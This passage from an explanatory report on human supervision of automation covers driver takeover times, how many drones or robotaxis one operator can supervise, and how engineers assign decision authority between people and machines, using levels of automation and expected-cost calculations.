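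The published means also leave out some slow drivers, because participants who didn't respond before the collision have no takeover time to average. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, and people respond about a second faster the second time. A driver whose car has worked perfectly for a year is more like a participant in their first trial, and isn't expecting a test.

Simulators may also make people slower to take over, since a simulated crash can't hurt them. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculated a mean takeover time of only 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers in data from four vehicle manufacturers. They reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers don't agree on a single takeover time for all situations.

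Some cars request a takeover too late for the driver to respond in time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes real-vehicle tests in which two cars reached the limits of their lane keeping. The request came about 0.56 seconds before one car left its lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did. Both times are shorter than the shortest mean time in the meta-analysis.

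### What happens after the driver takes over

Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate movement, commonly defined as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. The driver doesn't yet have full control of the car. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) found in two simulator experiments that speed and steering took eight to ten seconds to settle, and that heart rate and skin conductance took longer.

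*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of partially automated cars on real roads. Excluding turns, lane changes and stops at lights left 6,206 takeovers to analyze. In 65.6% of the analyzed takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had started to act before the system switched off, and so was evidently watching the road.

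In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at the moment of handover. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. The conflicts took a median of 2.1 seconds to resolve, and about a quarter had not resolved after five seconds.

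This doesn't show that the drivers braked badly. With a gap of s metres, a closing speed of c metres per second and relative braking of b metres per second squared, the time to collision changes at the rate

−1 + s·b / c²

The time to collision keeps falling until the braking, b, exceeds c²/s, where c is the closing speed and s is the gap. Avoiding the collision takes only half as much braking, c²/(2s). For example, if the gap is 30 metres and the car is closing at 10 metres per second, steady braking of 2 metres per second squared stops the closing after 25 metres, but the time to collision still falls at first. The result shows that the last term of the time budget, the wait for an action to take effect, is long enough to matter. Wang and Zhou also reviewed 323 cases of rapid closing, and in 40% of them the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover.

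The drivers in these recordings all took over. A driver who should have taken over and didn't would not appear in the data.

Liang and colleagues allow for the period after takeover by splitting the budget in two:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

In the studies Liang and colleagues compared, researchers recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, the takeover took 2.65 seconds of the budget and the buffer took 6.00 seconds. In one experiment with buffers of 3 to 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the chosen rate. Many studies use a total budget of 7 seconds, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers given that long have a poor grasp of the situation and that most may need longer in real traffic.

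They would prefer the car to predict how long its current driver will need and request a takeover earlier if, for example, the driver is holding a phone. They also warn against making the request much too early, since a driver who sees nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm. Their evidence for this warning is qualitative, and nobody has established the best buffer length.

### When the machine no longer behaves as it did

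All these times assume that the car responds normally once the driver takes over, but after a fault it may not. *Predicting Human Control Adaptation from Statistical Variations in Tracking Error* (van Ham, Pool and Mulder, 2022) cites work from 1964 which found that people generally need two to five seconds to adapt when a machine's dynamics suddenly change. The operator first detects the change, then identifies the new behaviour, and then changes how they control the machine.

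To study the detection phase, Van Ham and colleagues had six trained people track a target and press a button when they thought the machine had changed. Their responses best fit a rule in which a person notices a change when the error, or its rate of change, exceeds 3.9 times its usual standard deviation. The rule predicted detection too early in about 9% of cases and failed to predict it in about 12%.

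If the rule is right, skilled operators notice a disturbance sooner partly because their ordinary errors are smaller, so smaller disturbances stand out. Someone who has just taken over has no recent errors of their own to compare with. The six participants were also already in control and had been told to look for changes, so a supervisor would probably need longer than two to five seconds. That time is in addition to the time needed to notice the failure and reach the controls.

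### How designers fix a budget

A carmaker can't know who will be driving, so rules have to set what happens when the driver is slow to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers cars that keep their lane automatically. When such a car needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand. If the driver doesn't respond, the car carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, normally slowing to a stop.

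The amended version, in force since January 2023, allows speeds of up to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). An earlier text from UNECE requires the car to suspend films and other non-driving material on its own displays as soon as the takeover demand begins. This doesn't stop the driver from holding a phone, which delays the driver more, according to the meta-analysis. Separate UN rules for fully autonomous vehicles take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

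Partially automated cars have given drivers much more time to respond. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) used owners' videos to reconstruct how a Tesla of around 2017 responded to a driver who wasn't holding the wheel. The display border began to pulse 2 seconds after the first message, and the first beeps came at 15 seconds. The car started to slow at 30 seconds and switched on its hazard lights at 37. At 130 km/h, it would have covered more than a kilometre before it began to slow. These alerts were reminders for an inattentive driver, though, not warnings of a known fault.

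In their safety analyses, nuclear engineers may count on an operator's action only after a minimum time, typically tens of minutes, and automatic systems have to handle anything more urgent. The minimum gives operators time to diagnose the problem as well as to act on it. They may still take longer, as the long delay at Three Mile Island showed.

Bainbridge set out the same principle for process plants in general. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what's wrong, manual shutdown is acceptable. If there is less time than that, heavily practised responses can give the operator more time, and automatic systems can take any actions the operator can't fit in. A failure that develops within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't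 provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. Aircraft designers also make assumptions about how fast pilots will respond, as became clear after the 737 MAX crashes.

### A budget at motorway speed

Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h, or 36 metres per second, when its sensors detect a stationary lorry in its lane. The car asks the driver to take over T seconds before it would hit the lorry. Braking from speed v at a metres per second squared takes v²/(2a) metres, a distance the car would otherwise cover in v/(2a) seconds. The driver must therefore start to brake within

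T − v/(2a)

With firm braking of 6 metres per second squared, v/(2a) is 3 seconds. The last column uses the spread of takeover times assumed in the earlier calculation.

| Time budget | Distance to the lorry | Time left to start braking | Drivers who brake too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 253 m | 4 s | 1 in 7 |
| 10 s | 361 m | 7 s | 1 in 80 |
| 15 s | 542 m | 12 s | 1 in 3,000 |

An average driver would take over in time with any of these time budgets, but with 7 seconds, far too many people would be too late. The true figures could be better or worse, because some late drivers could steer around the lorry if the next lane were free, and some drivers who touch the brake in time would not press it hard enough at first.

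An automatic stop protects drivers who are slow to take over, but the car has to request a takeover earlier. If it waits 10 seconds for the driver and then brakes gently, at 4 metres per second squared, the braking adds 4.5 seconds to the time budget. The car has to issue its request 14.5 seconds ahead, when the lorry is 524 metres away. It can do that for a motorway exit on its map, but few car sensors can reliably detect a stationary lorry at half a kilometre. If the car first detects the lorry at 200 metres, it has 5.5 seconds, and it has to start braking without waiting for the driver.

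## How many systems can one person supervise?

A driver has only one car to take over, but someone who supervises several machines may be busy with one when another needs help, and the wait uses up part of the second machine's time budget. Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can supervise without loss of performance. In the early 2000s, computer scientists at Brigham Young University worked out a simple way to estimate it.

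### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time is how long a machine runs acceptably while nobody attends to it. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used it as their measure of a robot's autonomy. Interaction time is how long the operator takes to bring one machine back to an acceptable state, including the time spent working out what is wrong. While one machine runs unattended, the operator can help others in turn, so

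fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly acceptably for 120 seconds without attention, and each interaction takes 20 seconds. The operator can help six other drones before the first one needs attention again, so one person can supervise seven drones.

That schedule has no slack. The operator works every second, and each drone has to need help exactly when the operator finishes with the one before. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the time a machine spends waiting for attention:

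fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 20 seconds of waiting, each drone costs 40 seconds instead of 20, and the operator can supervise only four.

A machine may wait because the operator is helping another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. The formula works best for unnoticed problems, since the operator gets nothing done in that time. When machines queue, the time one spends waiting is already part of another's interaction time, so the formula counts it twice and probably underestimates how many machines one person can supervise.

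### Why waiting grows near full load

Requests for help arrive at irregular intervals. Two drones may need help in the same minute and none in the next, and the operator can't use the idle minute to handle requests that haven't arrived yet. When the load is light, the operator can clear a queue in the next gap. Near full load there are few gaps, so new requests arrive before the operator has dealt with the old ones.

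The table shows results from a standard queueing model of the same drones. The model assumes that neglect and interaction times vary randomly around their averages of 120 and 20 seconds, and that the operator notices every request immediately.

| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 3 s |
| 4 | 53% | 11 s |
| 5 | 64% | 16 s |
| 6 | 74% | 23 s |
| 7 | 81% | 32 s |
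| 10 | 96% | 69 s |

A drone that is already waiting can't make another request, which limits the queue in a small group. In a large fleet, requests keep coming however long the queue is. With 20-second interactions, the queueing formula from the six-dials example gives an average wait of 10 seconds when the operator is busy half the time, 90 seconds at 90% and 190 seconds at 95%.

Utilisation is the share of time an operator spends working on a task. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once utilisation passed 70%. In the drone example, utilisation passes 70% between five and six drones, so five is a more realistic limit than seven. In a simulation of several operators working together, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also found evidence that people may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

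### A more capable machine or a better screen

In the first formula, halving the interaction time with a better screen raises fan-out as much as doubling the neglect time with a more capable machine. But interaction time can only fall so far, because the operator still has to choose which machine to help, recall what it was doing, understand the problem and give a command, and a screen speeds up only some of that. Neglect time has no such limit. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) gives the example of a factory robot that takes a day to set up and then runs for months.

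Olsen and Wood also tested the idea by having people race in groups of eight, for cash prizes, to find ten targets in simulated mazes. Each person had 18 robots to direct. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots making progress at any moment. They varied the robots' abilities, then repeated the races on a smaller display, where people had to scroll around the maze.

| Robot | Fan-out, full display | Fan-out, smaller display |
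|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 4.0 |

The worse display cut fan-out by about a fifth, while the best robots more than tripled it. People with the planning robots did better on the bad display than people with the bouncing robots did on the good one. (A more drastic change to the display might have mattered more, so the exact comparison means little.)

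Fan-out also depended on the task. In mazes with fewer obstacles, fan-out for the planning robots reached 9.1. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robots, fan-out fell from 2.5 to 0.9, so people couldn't keep even one robot going all the time. A faster robot reaches the next obstacle sooner, which shortens its neglect time.

The machine's ability alone doesn't determine neglect time, either. Olsen and Wood first measured it by leaving robots alone until they got stuck. The results were too high because, in the races, people redirected robots early when they saw trouble ahead, or gave them only short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones. An operator who checks a machine every two minutes doesn't benefit from its ability to run unattended for ten.

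To lengthen neglect time, designers have to let the machine make more decisions, and operators have to allow it to. Each decision the machine can make without approval means one fewer interruption for the operator. If a person must approve every important action, each one still interrupts them, even when the machine could have acted correctly on its own.

### Experiments with several aircraft

Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, supervise four simulated aircraft on bombing missions. The aircraft flew themselves, and the participants changed the plans when targets or threats changed. Each used one of four versions of a scheduling aid. In the busier of two half-hour sessions, accounting for the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator lowered the predicted fan-out, the number of aircraft one person can supervise, by 36% to 67%.

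Most of the waiting, 63% in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one, occurred because participants didn't notice that an aircraft needed attention, even though they were doing nothing else. The participants who struggled most had an aid that highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked the aircraft. The 36% reduction came with the version that let the computer arm and fire by itself unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the ranking is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be cautious about displays that give the operator more to do.

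In an earlier missile-control experiment that Cummings and colleagues describe, people supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. They performed significantly worse with 16, whether the pace was slow or fast. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, cite limits of 16 missiles for one operator and 17 aircraft for an air traffic controller. Since performance had already dropped at 16 missiles, the limit for that task was probably between 12 and 16. Chen and colleagues add that one person can supervise fewer vehicles when the vehicles need more manual control. In the simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, the limit ranged from 1 to 12 aircraft.

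Sudden changes in the number of systems can also make supervisors less accurate. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and asked them the colour of the one that had vanished. Accuracy fell when the number of drones jumped by eight or more from one clip to the next, but smaller changes made no clear difference. People tended to rate the work as harder after a small decrease than when the number had stayed the same. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to set a universal limit on how many drones one person can supervise, because the limit varies so much with the task and the way people control the drones.

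### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried much larger numbers in a programme called OFFSET. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, conclude that one person can. In November 2021, their team sent small drones and ground robots through a mock town at Fort Campbell, an army base. In most shifts, a single commander in a virtual reality headset directed them. In one shift, the team started with 91 real vehicles and added 30 simulated ones after the first 35 minutes. The commander deployed 103 different vehicles in total, but not all at once.

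The commander gave orders rather than steering any of these vehicles. A typical order was to survey a building, and a program then picked nearby vehicles with suitable cameras. The vehicles planned their own routes, tried to get past whatever blocked them, and returned to the launch area when finished. Much of the mission followed a plan the team had prepared in advance.

Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's workload from measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech. Only 377 of the 12,181 estimates, about 3%, passed the threshold for overload, but they came from eight of the twelve recorded shifts. In the first 35 minutes of one shift, while important visitors watched, the share was 16%. The longest continuous overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, while the commander tried to get orders through during a network failure. Workload seems to have depended more on how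 much was going wrong than on how many robots were deployed.

Both commanders had helped develop the system and had years of practice. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used a model to estimate the visual part of the workload. Stress can also raise heart rate without any extra work. The 3% could therefore be too high or too low.

The ratio of one person to a hundred robots also doesn't count the rest of the crew. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and walked through the launch area to reactivate drones that simulated enemies had disabled. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), about an OFFSET team that was organised differently, lists five roles, including a swarm operator and an engineer who looked after the swarm's health. That team's commander made the plans but didn't command the swarm directly.

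### Remote staff for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis now operate with a similar ratio every day. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per person. The ratio is lower if only cars on the road are counted, because some of the fleet will be parked or charging.

Waymo's remote assistance workers don't watch the cars continuously. When a car is unsure what to do, it sends them a question and may use or reject the answer. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that the workers can't steer or drive the cars, and that only a response team in the United States could move a stopped car.

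Other companies let remote staff do more. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compares replies from seven companies. Tesla told the senator that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. All seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

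None of the companies would disclose how often their staff step in, so outsiders can't calculate the cars' neglect time. Waymo's other figures set an upper limit on how much help its cars get. Seventy people on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and the cars give more than 400,000 rides in that time. The staff can therefore spend at most 1 minute 46 seconds on an average ride, or about 74 seconds if they are busy 70% of the time, though the real figure could be far lower.

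Sharing the work among many people shortens the queue. Suppose one operator is busy 80% of the time with interactions that average 20 seconds but vary randomly in length. A machine that needs attention then waits 80 seconds on average. If ten operators share ten times as many machines, each operator is just as busy, but the average wait falls to 4 seconds because somebody is usually free. Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson (2023) study this kind of sharing for small drones in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*. Government and industry are still working out how these operators should coordinate.

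### When problems arrive together

A shared team's short waits depend on machines needing help at unrelated times. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but that many first asked staff for confirmation, creating a backlog that added to the congestion. If 500 cars ask at once and each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 people need more than three and a half minutes to answer them all. A surge that short would barely change the weekly average that a company might use to set its staffing.

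Such a delay is tolerable because the cars can stop, though a stopped car can block an ambulance. Aircraft that can't hover have less time to wait.

Fan-out estimates also assume that the machines work independently, as Crandall and Cummings (2007) state. If three robots are carrying one beam, a fault in one stops all three, and the operator has to understand how they affect each other before moving any of them. Coordination can also save work, since one order in OFFSET could send a group of drones to a building. The supervisor's load therefore depends more on the number of separate problems than on the number of machines. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) report software that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft, but the load on a supervisor would depend on how many of the 200 needed a different decision at the same time.

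Regulators have mostly set fixed limits. The FAA's 2016 rules for small commercial drones barred a pilot from flying more than one at a time without a waiver. Drone light show companies got waivers to fly hundreds of drones in a programmed routine. In China, regulators long required about one remote operator for every three driverless cars but have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

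Inspectors can easily check a fixed ratio of staff to cars, but it requires as many staff for cars that request help once a day as for cars that request it every ten minutes. A limit on how long a car may wait for an answer would match the actual risk more closely. Companies would have to meet that limit even when hundreds of cars request help at once.

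## How do engineers decide whether the person or the system should have authority?

One person can supervise more machines if each machine is allowed to make more decisions without human approval, but someone has to choose which ones. Decision authority is the right to act without waiting for the other party's consent. The oldest way to assign it is to compare what people and machines do well.

### Fitts's list

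The psychologist Paul Fitts published the best-known comparison of people and machines in a 1951 report on air traffic control. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces it. Fitts judged people better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for long periods, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. He judged machines better at responding quickly with precise force, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning from rules to particular cases, and doing many things at once. The obvious way to divide the work is to give each job to whichever does it better.

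Fitts limited the 1951 comparison to "present-day machines", and parts of it are out of date. Computers now store far more than any person can remember and often recognise patterns better, while people's reaction times have not changed.

An updated list would still have other problems. Sheridan objected that engineers need figures for how well people and machines do a job in its particular setting, and mostly don't have them. The better choice can also change during a shift, because someone who outperforms the computer at the start may not after ten hours of work. Giving one job to a computer can also affect how well a person does another. A computer may hold a course better than a pilot does, but a pilot who no longer steers is slower to notice when the aircraft starts to handle differently. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, warn that dividing work one function at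 a time can leave the operator with an incoherent collection of tasks.

Companies often assign work without comparing how well people and machines would do it. Some automate everything they can and leave the rest to the operator, a practice Bainbridge criticised. Others automate a job only if the machine costs less than the person. In both cases, the company doesn't consider how well the operator will be able to do the remaining work.

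Lee and Seppelt still take one piece of general advice from the list, to leave the big picture to people and the details to automation. This fits Sheridan's arrangement, in which a computer runs a fast inner loop and a person runs a slow outer loop. But the advice doesn't settle who should decide in an emergency, when a detail may matter most.

### Levels and stages of automation

In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank published a scale of ten levels of automation in a study of undersea robots that people controlled from a distance. This is the simplified version that Inagaki gives:

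| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all |
| 2 | Lists all the possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
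| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

Decision authority passes from the person to the system between levels 5 and 6. The Patriot missile system's semi-automatic mode is at level 5, which Lee and Seppelt call "management by consent", and its automatic mode is at level 6, which they call "management by exception". Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator finds out afterwards.

A single number can't describe most machines, though. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed setting a level separately for each of four functions. Inagaki illustrates them mostly with equipment from aircraft:

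| Function | Example |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | The fire bell stays silent during take-off until the aircraft has climbed to, say, 400 feet |
| Analysing it | A map colours the terrain red, amber or green according to its height relative to the aircraft |
| Deciding | A collision-avoidance system tells the pilots to climb |
| Acting | An autopilot moves the controls |

The collision-avoidance system Inagaki describes gathers and analyses information without the pilots' help and recommends a manoeuvre. But it isn't connected to the controls, so the pilots have to start the manoeuvre themselves, within five seconds.

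A committee of the US National Research Council used this approach to advise on air traffic control. It concluded that computers should do most of the gathering and analysis, while human controllers should make the decisions with some help from decision aids. Its published recommendations allow more automation of decisions when the risk is low. Designers still divide the work in a similar way. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié and Kebir (2026) describe a digital assistant whose rules limit it to supporting functions. They asked expert controllers how much could acceptably be delegated.

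### Routine work and failures

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, report that students clearing targets from a screen did best when the computer helped carry out their choices. But when the automation failed, students who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse.

Automating the choice between options lowered workload and improved people's awareness of the situation, but it improved performance only slightly. When the person and the computer generated the options together, they performed significantly worse than either did alone.

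In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the result always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with amount of automation |
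|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally helped with routine work and made failures harder to handle. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare this to felling trees, because the tallest fall hardest. ("DOA" is short for degree of automation.)

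Performance seemed to drop much more after a breakdown when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. Among the six experiments that crossed this line, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But only two of the six measured this, and both came from the same research group, so the correlation is weaker support than it appears for automating the analysis and leaving the decision to a person.

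The method also uses only the direction of each significant difference, not its size, so it can't show whether an improvement on every working day is worth a worse result on the one day in a thousand when the automation fails.

### Evidence from working professionals

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that these results apply to professionals doing complex work. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. In routine work, more automation improved performance in one of the four, worsened it in another and made no clear difference in the other two. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured recovery from a breakdown, and it found no effect.

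*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) gives the full results of an experiment in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scale simulator with four levels of automated procedures. The level of automation made no significant difference to performance or workload, and the operators' awareness of the situation improved with more automation.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the automation under test never failed. A valve in the plant didn't close, but the computer that guided operators through their procedures kept working, and one would expect a working aid to help with a faulty valve. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, and it tested awareness by asking operators which readings were important rather than what the readings currently were. The operators' ratings of their own experience did fit the theory, with more signs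 of being out of the loop at higher levels of automation.

The point about the valve is strong enough that the experiment can't count as a refutation. But there is still no evidence that professionals do suffer the effect, and Wickens and colleagues agree that the question is open for real workplaces. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues also studied a complex control job and found that perceived workload fell with each increase in automation, even during disruptions. Performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. This result doesn't settle the question either, because a disruption is not the same as a failure of the automation.

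Some people who build or operate automated systems have given up on levels for a more practical reason. Jamieson and Skraaning cite an FAA report on airlines that wrote policies around a fixed hierarchy of levels and later dropped them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle in many combinations, which don't form a hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody did. According to the slides for *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning had been studying automation in realistic simulators since 1997. They think more detailed levels won't improve the predictions.

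Even where levels of automation apply, the best one depends on what engineers want to improve. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated the emergency procedure for a leaking steam generator in a nuclear plant. The procedure finished fastest at level 6, in which the operator has a limited time to veto the computer's action. The operator's workload was lightest at level 7, in which the computer acts and then reports. To choose between the two, engineers need a way to weigh a faster response against a lighter workload.

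### Putting a cost on each choice

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, propose comparing the person and the machine by the expected cost of their mistakes. In a simple form, the expected cost each time someone or something has to judge whether a failure has occurred is

p · m · M + (1 − p) · f · N

Engineers give authority to the person or the machine, whichever has the lower expected loss from errors. That loss is pmM + (1 − p)fN, where p is the probability of a real failure, m is the probability of missing it, M is the loss from missing it, f is the probability of acting when nothing is wrong, and N is the loss from that needless action. The values of p, M and N are the same whoever decides, so only the error rates m and f affect the comparison.

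When damage grows with time, even a correct response allows some damage, and a longer delay allows more. Suppose a plant has 1,000 alarms, of which 100 are real. Each real fault has done 1 unit of damage when the alarm goes off, and the damage doubles every 2 seconds until a person or machine stops it. The machine acts 0.1 seconds after every alarm, real or false. A person takes 8 seconds, catches every real fault, and ignores 90% of the false alarms. Let c be the harm done by one needless action, measured in the same units.

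The machine lets each real fault grow to 2^(0.1/2), or 1.04 units, and acts needlessly 900 times:

machine: 103.5 + 900c

In 8 seconds the damage doubles four times, to 16 units, but the person acts needlessly only 90 times:

person: 1,600 + 90c

The two totals are equal when 810c = 1,496.5, which gives c ≈ 1.85. If a needless action costs less than 1.85 units, the machine should act without waiting. If it costs more, the person's judgement is worth the delay. The result is very sensitive to the doubling time:

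| Doubling time | Damage per real fault if the machine acts | Damage if the person acts | Automatic action is cheaper if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 1.04 | 16 | 1.85 |
| 5 s | 1.01 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| 10 s | 1.01 | 1.7 | 0.09 |
| 60 s | 1.00 | 1.1 | 0.012 |

With a doubling time of 60 seconds, automatic action makes sense only if a needless action causes almost no loss. If a needless shutdown causes a loss of 0.5 units, the machine should have authority over the fast fault and the person over the slow one, even though their abilities are the same in both cases. Fitts's list can't show this because it compares abilities and leaves out how quickly the controlled system changes.

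The proportion of real alarms matters nearly as much. If only 10 of the 1,000 alarms are real, the threshold for the 2-second fault falls from 1.85 to 0.17, because there are fewer real faults to justify the needless actions.

The example assumes that every response takes exactly 8 seconds, which makes human supervision look safer than it is. If half the responses take 4 seconds and half take 12, the average is still 8, but the average damage per real fault rises from 16 units to 34, and the threshold rises from 1.85 to about 4.1. When damage grows this quickly, the slow responses account for most of it. But damage can't double forever. If the worst possible loss is 10 units and every response takes 8 seconds, the threshold falls from 1.85 to 1.1.

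The example also leaves out the chance that someone misses a real fault. An operator who knows that nine alarms in ten are false may start to ignore them, and a busy one may not get to the next alarm for a minute. The machine could instead wait half a second for a second reading, or take a mild action that the operator can reverse. Either might lead to smaller losses than both of the choices compared here.

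Error rates may change once the machine has authority. Lee and Seppelt report that drivers of cars with anti-lock brakes tend to drive faster and follow more closely, so they lose some of the safety the brakes should have added. Lee and Seppelt also cite evidence that people put in less effort when automation is available to share a task. An engineer who measures operators' error rates before installing the automation may therefore be using the wrong figures.

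### Deciding whether to stop a take-off

Inagaki applied this kind of calculation to an engine failure during take-off. Pilots use a decision speed, V1, that depends on the aircraft's weight, the weather and the runway. If the engine fails below V1, they should stop. At or above V1, they should take off and then make an emergency landing. The rule is simple, but they have only a second or two to notice the alert, judge what has happened, decide, and start to slow the aircraft.

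Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an alert for different ways of assigning authority. In the model, the alert may be false, and the pilot may hesitate or misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure. The loss from each wrong or late decision varies with the circumstances.

Inagaki concluded that engineers should neither fully automate the decision whether to abort a takeoff nor always leave it to the pilot. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, the highest speed at which it can still stop safely on the runway, and the computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, who should decide depends on the situation.

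Near V1, even a short hesitation before stopping uses a lot of runway. As a rough calculation, suppose the aircraft is moving at 75 metres per second, is accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, and can brake at 3 metres per second squared. A pilot who waits two seconds before braking uses 154 metres of runway during the wait and about another 103 to lose the extra speed. The hesitation therefore uses nearly 260 metres when there is least runway to spare. Early in the take-off, the same hesitation uses less runway and there is plenty left, so the pilot has time to recognise a false alert.

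Part of the difficulty comes from the display. An "Engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and the pilot has to work out which applies. Inagaki showed that if pilots are to have authority at all times, the display should show "go" or "abort" directly. But in experiments with Takae and Moray, he found that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority passed between the pilot and the computer.

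*Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (1995) makes a general argument against the principle that a human must always be in control. That principle, known as human-centred automation, had wide support among cockpit designers.

### When a warning isn't enough

A designer who wants the person to keep authority can have the machine warn instead of act. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare the two for a driver who hasn't braked although the car ahead is slowing sharply:

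chance that a warning prevents the crash = a · b · r

chance that automatic braking prevents it = a · b

Here a is the chance that the car detects the danger, b is the chance that it detects that the driver isn't braking, and r is the chance that the driver responds to the warning in time. If these are 0.95, 0.99 and 0.8, a warning prevents 75% of the crashes and automatic braking prevents 94%. A warning can never prevent more crashes than automatic braking, because it also requires the driver to respond in time.

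False alarms are equally likely whether a system warns the driver or brakes automatically, but the consequences differ. An unnecessary warning is annoying, while unnecessary hard braking may cause a rear-end collision. A computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, and it can wait longer if it brakes automatically, because a driver needs time to react to a warning.

Drivers care about how a system intervenes as well as how many crashes it prevents. In simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automatic braking. They were less willing to accept a system that blocked unsafe lane changes, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. As a compromise, they describe a steering wheel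 that stiffens when a lane change looks dangerous, but that the driver can still turn by pushing harder.

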